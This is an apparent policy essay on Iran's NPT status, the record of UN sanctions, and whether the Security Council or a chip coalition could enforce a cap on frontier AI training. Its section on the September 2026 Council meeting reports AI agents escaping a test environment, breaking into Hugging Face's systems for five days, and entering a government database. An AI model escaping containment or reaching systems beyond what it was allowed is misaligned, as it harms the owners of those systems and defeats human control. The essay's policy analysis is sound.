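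In June Iran used its NPT membership in a bargain with the United States. It reaffirmed the treaty and promised not to build nuclear weapons in a memorandum between the two countries, according to Мамаев (2026) in *В Иране заявили, что не выходили из договора о нераспространении ядерного оружия*. The memorandum was supposed to lead to a final agreement within 60 days but lasted less than three weeks. President Trump declared the ceasefire over on 8 July and American strikes resumed, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *伊朗尚未决定退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (2026).

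More bills followed in the autumn. Lawmakers submitted one to parliament's Presiding Board in September, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said the decision on withdrawal depended on American behavior. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) quotes him as adding that Iran still followed the late Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons, but that "we do not know what will happen in the future".

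Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that parliament was debating withdrawal again in mid-November. But Iran had given no formal notice under Article X. On 23 November the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said that Iran was still a party and that the ministry had received no decision to leave, according to Vesti.az's *Багаи*.

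### Why Iran may gain more by staying

Several analysts think Iran gains more from threatening to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than it would from leaving. In DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026), the security researcher Shahin Modarres argues that Iran can keep others uncertain about its abilities and intentions by staying in the treaty while limiting inspections. Leaving would turn "a dispute over compliance into an explicit declaration of intent".

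Before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and the IAEA has not been able to verify where much of it is. Mukhatzhanova reports that Iran later let inspectors back into undamaged sites but not the bombed ones, which include all its enrichment plants. She warns that the agency could permanently lose track of the material.

The notice period is another reason to stay. Behrooz Bayat, a former consultant to the IAEA, told DW that other governments would almost certainly see a withdrawal as a step toward a bomb, or at least toward keeping the option open. They would then have three months to decide whether to attack. He added that leaving could complicate Russia's work at Iran's Bushehr power plant.

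Membership in the treaty has not protected Iran, however. Israel attacked the day after the Board's finding of noncompliance in June 2025, which left Iran no time to respond, and the 2026 war began during negotiations. Iranian leaders may conclude that they are suffering the consequences of a weapons program without having the weapons. That is a serious argument for building a bomb, but a weaker one for giving three months' notice of withdrawal first. A government that had decided to build one would probably do better to work in secret and give notice afterwards, if at all.

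Leaving the NPT might also free Iran from fewer obligations than supporters of withdrawal expect. Joyner argued during the earlier round of sanctions that withdrawal would put Iran on the same legal footing as Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. But North Korea remains under Council orders, so its position differs from that of the other three, and Iran's may too. If snapback was valid, the ban on enrichment rests on the Charter and would survive withdrawal. The restored resolutions also require Iran to comply with its safeguards agreement, but that agreement ends with NPT membership, and the Council did not separately impose the NPT's terms on Iran as it did on North Korea. If Russia and China are right that snapback was invalid, no Council order remains, and either could veto a new one.

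### How often UN sanctions work

The best comparative evidence comes from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials. It studied all 23 UN programs of targeted sanctions from 1991 to 2014. Targeted sanctions apply to particular people, goods or sectors rather than a whole economy. The group divided the programs into 63 episodes, starting a new one whenever the measures or their main purpose changed.

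Researchers then judged each episode against up to three aims. Sanctions can coerce a target into changing its behavior, constrain it by making the forbidden activity costlier, or signal that it has broken an international norm. Biersteker and Hudáková report these results:

| Rating | Coercing | Constraining | Signaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective | 10% | 27% | 27% |
| Mixed | 10% | 17% | 30% |
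| Ineffective | 80% | 56% | 43% |

Non-proliferation was the main aim in seven sanctions episodes, four on Iran and three on North Korea. The researchers rated none of the seven effective at coercing, constraining or signalling. All seven had mixed results at signalling and three had mixed results at constraining, but only the first North Korean episode, from 2006 to 2009, had even a mixed result at coercing. By contrast, sanctions constrained terrorist groups and their backers in two-thirds of the counterterrorism episodes where that was the aim.

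These figures probably understate what sanctions can do about nuclear programs, because the Council tends to use sanctions on hard cases and the study ended before the 2015 deal, which might have improved Iran's rating. But even a success may not be the Council's doing, since diplomacy accompanied 97 percent of all the episodes in the study and other governments' own sanctions accompanied 63 percent. The nuclear figures also cover only seven episodes in two countries, and the ratings depend on expert judgment, so researchers could reasonably disagree about a label like "mixed".

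Defenders of sanctions point out that they can also influence states other than the target. Biersteker and Bergeijk suggest that states tempted to copy the target may see the stigma and decide to comply. This may have happened with nuclear weapons, since no country has followed North Korea out of the NPT. But most NPT members never wanted a bomb, and nobody can count the governments that changed their minds. India's neighbors and rivals also saw nuclear suppliers reward India in 2008, even though the Council had condemned it.

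### The four cases side by side

| Case | Binding decision? | Protection by a permanent member? | Did conduct change? | Other explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israel, from 1981 | No | Yes, the United States | No | None needed |
| India and Pakistan, from 1998 | Arguably on tests, otherwise no | Partial; no sanctions from the Council | No announced tests, but larger arsenals | Their own moratoriums; American sanctions; for India, later trade |
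| Iran, 2006 to 2015 | Yes | Limited; Russia and China softened the drafts | Yes, but only from 2013 | American and European sanctions; a new president; acceptance of some enrichment |
| Iran, since September 2025 | Disputed | Yes, Russia and China | Still in the NPT, with much less inspection | American and Israeli attacks |

Iran before 2015 was about as favorable a case for compulsion as the Council is likely to get. The orders were binding, all five permanent members voted for them, and Iran had no nuclear weapons and depended on selling oil. Even so, Iran did not obey until other governments added much heavier sanctions and offered terms it could accept. It then complied with the deal more fully than it ever had with the orders, at least until the United States left the deal.

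Protection by a permanent member helps to explain the weak response to Israel, but it doesn't explain why the Council imposed no sanctions on India and Pakistan. In 1998 all five permanent members joined in condemning the two countries, but none wanted to impose Council sanctions on states that already had the bomb and were not going to give it up. Timing probably mattered more in that case than any single veto, because the Council acted only after the tests.

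The record therefore contains less evidence than it seems to about the states that never joined the NPT. The Council has not ordered any of them to disarm or admit inspectors, so nobody knows whether they would have defied such an order in the 1970s or 1980s, when their programs were smaller. The votes do show that the permanent members have never been willing to issue one in the treaty's more than fifty years.

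## Which foundation could reach states that refuse an AI regime

Lawyers could defend a Security Council finding that advanced AI threatens the peace. But the Council appears to have adopted no resolution on frontier AI (the most capable systems), and the United States opposes any new global structure to control them. In the nuclear cases, smaller powers refused rules that suited all five permanent members, whereas the states most likely to refuse an AI regime include a permanent member that leads the technology.

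### The Council's meeting of 23 September 2026

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency, and its second in December 2024, under an American one, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). In September 2026, France held the presidency and convened the first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control.

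The meeting followed a series of incidents. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built by the American company OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took about 17,600 actions there over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). On the day the Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics database in June.

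Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". He called for government licensing of frontier developers, a common definition of AI incidents, and a shared system for reporting them. He also rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted fast incident reporting and common standards for measuring what AI systems can do. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding ways for states to verify each other's commitments. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarizes these proposals. States could adopt nearly all of them by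 ordinary agreement, without a Chapter VII order.

France argued that AI falls within the Council's purview because it gives more people the expertise to carry out cyber, biological and chemical attacks, as Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains. The ambassador of Liberia, an elected member, made the broader claim that any technology that affects war-fighting, sovereignty and geopolitical stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

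The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause it or constrain it with a new global governance structure. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports his reply alongside the companies' appeals for safeguards. Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records that Kratsios had already declared at a Council meeting a year earlier that the United States would "totally reject" centralized international control of AI.

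China took nearly the opposite position. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for shared global governance and public oversight of technology companies, and warned against powers that seek "digital hegemony". He also wanted countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download. Such models may appeal to governments without AI companies of their own, but promoting them would be hard to combine with a regime that restricts who may have the most capable systems.

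Russia objected to the Council as a forum. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, argued that Western states dominate the Council and might use it to entrench their lead in AI, while Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats to be heard. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported that he wanted specialized UN bodies to handle AI-assisted cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Russia accepts talks among governments if they work by consensus. Because its objection concerns the Council's membership, better drafting would not overcome it.

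Britain agreed with the companies about the danger but plans to act mainly through the G20, a group of large economies that it chairs in 2027. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, including that people can step in when AI goes wrong and that independent experts can check developers. The G20 cannot bind its members or states outside it. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026) warns that Britain needs the support of the United States and China.

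### What governments have agreed elsewhere

The United States and China have made one small agreement. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with a dialogue on AI scheduled for November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs. The channel could help one side warn the other about an escaped agent, but as announced it does not limit anyone's training runs or give other countries a role.

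Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Still, both countries had signed a G20 text, the Carolina Principles, that discourages laws written specifically for AI. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* explains that the text asks governments to use existing rules and legislate only for "novel considerations". A government could invoke that exception to license frontier developers, or cite the principles as a reason to wait.

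Smaller powers want more, and Norway and Finland launched an initiative for international control of AI during the General Assembly's opening week. NTB's Norwegian wire report *Burnham* lists Germany, Canada and Ireland among the more than 20 countries that have joined. At a November summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)).

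Guterres repeated the call for a framework the next day, 24 November, at a Council debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. He said the Council had a "special duty" to keep competition over new technologies from destabilizing peace. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he added that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility. Those countries include two permanent members of the Council.

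None of these meetings seems to have led to a Council resolution. The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, written shortly before the September meeting, mentions debates and statements but no binding decision on AI. According to the paper, even a dedicated subsidiary body would need a consensus among the permanent members that does not exist. A binding cap on training runs would need far more agreement.

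### Could the Council find that AI threatens the peace?

Article 39 gives the Security Council broad discretion to decide what counts as a threat to the peace. The Council has already applied it to terrorism and proliferation in general, and to an epidemic, so it would not have to wait for an AI disaster or name a country. Its members would have to agree on which danger the finding describes.

Misuse by private groups would be the easiest threat to agree on. The Council could extend its finding in resolution 1540 to AI systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction. France based its argument in September on this kind of misuse.

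Loss of control is a harder case for the Council because there may be no attacker. The Ebola precedent suggests that the Council can act without one, but Ebola had killed more than 2,000 people and was overwhelming three governments when the Council acted. Runaway agents have so far mostly broken into computers. Supporters can reply that the Council should act before people die.

The Center on International Cooperation considers the link between AI and Article 39 underdeveloped, partly because the Council was designed to deal with identifiable actors and attributable conduct. The need to identify an actor seems a bigger problem for sanctions than for an Article 39 finding. The Council can call a danger a threat without knowing who will cause it, but it has to identify an attacker before it can freeze their assets.

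Politics would probably matter more than either difficulty. American companies built the agents in the best-documented incidents, so the United States would have to accept a finding based largely on what happened in American laboratories. Resolution 1540, by contrast, followed the exposure of a smuggling network in Pakistan, which had no veto. A finding about the race between states would be even more awkward because it would describe the conduct of two veto holders, the United States and China.

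### What a general resolution could order

Reporting serious incidents would be the least demanding duty for governments. Bengio, Altman and Amodei all wanted some form of reporting, and the United States and China accept the basic idea in their channel. The nuclear precedent, though, is a treaty, which states adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident. It requires a government to notify others of a nuclear accident that could send radiation across its borders. A Council order would also bind states that refuse to join such a treaty, but a government still could not report an incident that its companies had hidden from it.

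Licensing would follow the model of resolution 1540. The Council would order every state to ban unlicensed training of AI systems above some threshold on its territory and to punish violations. This approach would achieve much more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, because companies train most frontier AI systems and national licensing laws could regulate those companies directly.

The licensing model has two large gaps. A government could bring a laboratory under its own authority, which would take it outside the definition of a non-state actor. Or it could keep the laboratory private and grant every license it requested. To close the second gap, the resolution would have to set minimum conditions for a license and specify who judges whether a country applies them, which looks much like the global governance that Kratsios rejected. Trump has also argued that the United States needs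 no new AI-specific regulations (Reuters, *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful*, 2026). China already has rules on algorithms and training data, so licensing would probably change less there.

The Council could close the gap for government laboratories by limiting states themselves. It would decide that no state may train a system above the cap, whoever runs the project, and that every state must admit inspectors. No general resolution has limited what a government may build for itself, so this one would face every legal objection to Council legislation as well as the objections to an AI regime.

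A narrow order on biological weapons has better prospects. In September 2025, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system. Resolution 1540 also offers a starting point, because it covers technology that a state has put on its own control lists. If a government listed AI models that help design pathogens, its existing duty to guard and control such technology would apply to them. But this would stop few of the training runs that worry Bengio, since a developer could exclude biology from its system and still lose control of it.

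### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

North Korea's leaders decided to build their reactor and later to leave the NPT. With AI, a company may decide to start a dangerous training run before its government understands what the company is doing. Private ownership also gives governments ordinary tools that inspectors in North Korea never had, such as court orders, fines and the threat of closure. Those tools work only where a government wants to use them. A company can try to escape them by moving, though moving thousands of chips is slow and conspicuous.

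The finished product is also much easier to copy. A trained model consists of numbers called weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium to check whether any is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to find. Regimes also cannot recall models that developers have already published. After the July attack, Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model for part of its defense because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, and an attacker could take advantage of the same freedom. A cap on training can therefore slow the arrival of new systems but cannot remove existing ones.

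Computing chips are harder to replace than uranium, which many countries can mine. The regime's strongest means of pressure is therefore the physical supply of chips, which a few governments control. Quartz (2026) reports that the United States restricts exports of some advanced chips to China, and that Chinese authorities have discussed curbs on overseas access to their most capable models. Each of the two main AI powers can do much to decide which third countries get advanced AI without going through the Security Council.

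The fourth difference is speed. By the MIRI draft's figures, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, worth roughly $310 million at 2025 prices, could complete a training run a hundred times larger than the draft's cap in about 120 days. A running enrichment plant can also produce bomb material quickly, but it has few other uses, while data centers have many legal ones. From outside, a forbidden training run may look much like an ordinary one.

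The Security Council acted within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, the sarin attack near Damascus and North Korea's first nuclear test, but in each case the permanent members agreed and were responding to a visible event. When the permanent members disagreed about North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT, the Council took years to issue an order. Four months would be enough time for the Council to act only if the training run were detected early and no permanent member wanted to protect the state behind it.

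### Five states that do not keep the cap

Suppose a treaty caps the size of training runs and appoints inspectors to verify compliance. Its founders could rely on the treaty alone. They could instead persuade the Security Council to order all states to keep the cap, or to adopt a standing resolution that requires any state that leaves the treaty to keep admitting inspectors. Or they could form a coalition that denies chips to outsiders. The table shows which states each approach would legally bind if the founders secured it. It assumes that the first three states never joined the treaty and the other two did.

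| State | Treaty alone | Council order to all states | Treaty with standing resolution | Coalition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent member | None | Full duty | None | None |
| State it protects | None | Full duty | None | None |
| Large data centers, no protector | None | Full duty | None without a further vote | None |
| Importer of chips that withdraws | Until the notice period ends | Full duty | Inspection continues | Only terms it accepted as a member or buyer |
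| Government that cannot police its firms | Full duty | Full duty | Full duty | Only terms it accepted as a member or buyer |

A Council order looks much the best in the table, but it is also the least likely to pass. A permanent member that refused the cap would veto the order. A veto would also protect an ally that refused it, although a permanent member can always abstain.

The options for dealing with a permanent member that refuses depend on which one it is. Russia makes few advanced chips, so a coalition that included the United States and China could probably keep it far behind. China would be harder to hold back because it has its own chip industry. If the United States refused, the coalition would lose the country whose companies design most AI chips. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in theory withhold chipmaking machines, processors and memory, but all three depend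 on American military protection, the Netherlands through NATO, so they are very unlikely to try. The remaining options would be persuasion and perhaps a bargain in which China accepts the same limits as the United States.

The protected state is easier to reach if its protector joins. The treaty could forbid members to help outsiders exceed the cap, much as the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others get the bomb. The protector would then have to stop selling chips to its ally, renting it computing power or training models for it. The ally would lose its supplier, though the treaty would still not bind it. If the protector stayed out too, it could undo most of a chip embargo by selling the ally chips it had bought or made.

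The best candidate for a Council order is a country that has large data centers but no protector among the permanent members, because none of them would have a strong reason to veto the order. Malaysia comes close, since it is a major host of data centers and no permanent member is committed to defending it. Foreign companies also own many of the data centers in such countries, and their home governments could order them to stop a run without asking the Council. Sanctions would hurt a country whose economy depends on trade.

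The order could still fail to get nine votes. Elected members might see it as a rule that the Council enforces only against countries without powerful friends, and some would sympathize with Repkin's complaint about the Global South. Nuclear suppliers brought more Indian reactors under inspection by offering trade than the Council did by condemning India's nuclear tests. A coalition could similarly offer supervised computing power in return for inspection, which might work faster than an order.

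A standing resolution was designed for the party that imports chips and then withdraws. Under it, inspectors would keep their legal right to stay. If the government expelled them anyway, the founders would face the same problem the Council faced with North Korea, but with months to respond instead of years.

An embargo at that point would come late, because the chips would already be in the country. But chips wear out. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about half of them from faulty chips or their memory. A state without spare parts would have trouble running a large cluster for years, though it could probably finish one four-month run. Exporters would do better to rent out computing power from data centers in other member states. They could then end access on the day the customer gave notice, and the customer would have no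 chips to return. A government that feared foreign control would dislike this and might pay more for chips it could keep at home.

The last state on the list accepts the cap but cannot enforce it. An order adds little because the government already has a duty but lacks the staff, laws or expertise to carry it out. International law does not normally treat a private company's conduct as the state's own, but the state may be responsible for failing to prevent it. Punishing such a government could weaken it further. Help with inspection would be more useful, as would rules requiring chip sellers and data-center operators to check who their customers are. The Council or a coalition could also sanction the company, if it gave the company a way to contest the evidence.

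Strong states have this problem too. OpenAI operates in the United States, one of the world's best-equipped countries, and its agents still spent days inside another company's systems. The difference is that the US government could regulate OpenAI if it chose to.

### Taiwan and the chips

A coalition that wants to withhold chips needs the cooperation of Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based, but Taiwan does not belong to the UN or most treaties. In October 1971 the General Assembly recognized the government in Beijing as China's only representative, and Taiwan's government lost its seat. In Beijing's view, China's membership covers the island, so a Council order to China would apply there. But Beijing does not govern Taiwan and could not carry out the order there.

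The IAEA continued nuclear inspections in Taiwan under existing safeguards agreements after its Board recognized Beijing in December 1971. Taiwan's government had concluded those agreements in 1969 and 1971, the later one with the United States as a third party, and had ratified the NPT in 1970. The agency treats its relations with the authorities in Taiwan as non-governmental and lists the island as "Taiwan, China". Beijing joined the agency in 1984 and has tolerated the arrangement.

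American pressure did much to make inspections work in Taiwan, which relied on the United States for reactor fuel and defense. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of weapons work, and Washington made Taiwan shut down the research reactor that could have supplied plutonium. Inspectors had legal access, but Taiwan complied largely because it needed American protection.

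An AI regime could copy the legal form by having its inspectors sign an agreement with Taiwan's authorities and the American office that handles relations with them, without calling Taiwan a state. Taiwan could also accept the rules through its own law. It already applies some Security Council measures this way, and in September 2017 it suspended trade with North Korea although it had no seat at the UN. In 2025 it put the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC on its export control list.

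American export law also applies to TSMC, because TSMC uses American technology, and the company stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. But the control can be evaded. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor, and another Chinese company had apparently ordered the chip on Huawei's behalf.

Taiwan's chips would be harder to bring under inspection than its reactors were, for two reasons. Taiwan was a small nuclear customer that needed foreign fuel, whereas the coalition would need Taiwan's factories and would have to offer it something in return. China would also be a founder of the regime that MIRI proposes, with a say over its inspectors, and Taipei would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials into TSMC's plants, which form its most valuable industry and help protect it against attack. The IAEA lets governments refuse individual inspectors, which suggests a partial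 answer, but Beijing would have to accept that no Chinese inspectors would count Taiwan's chips.
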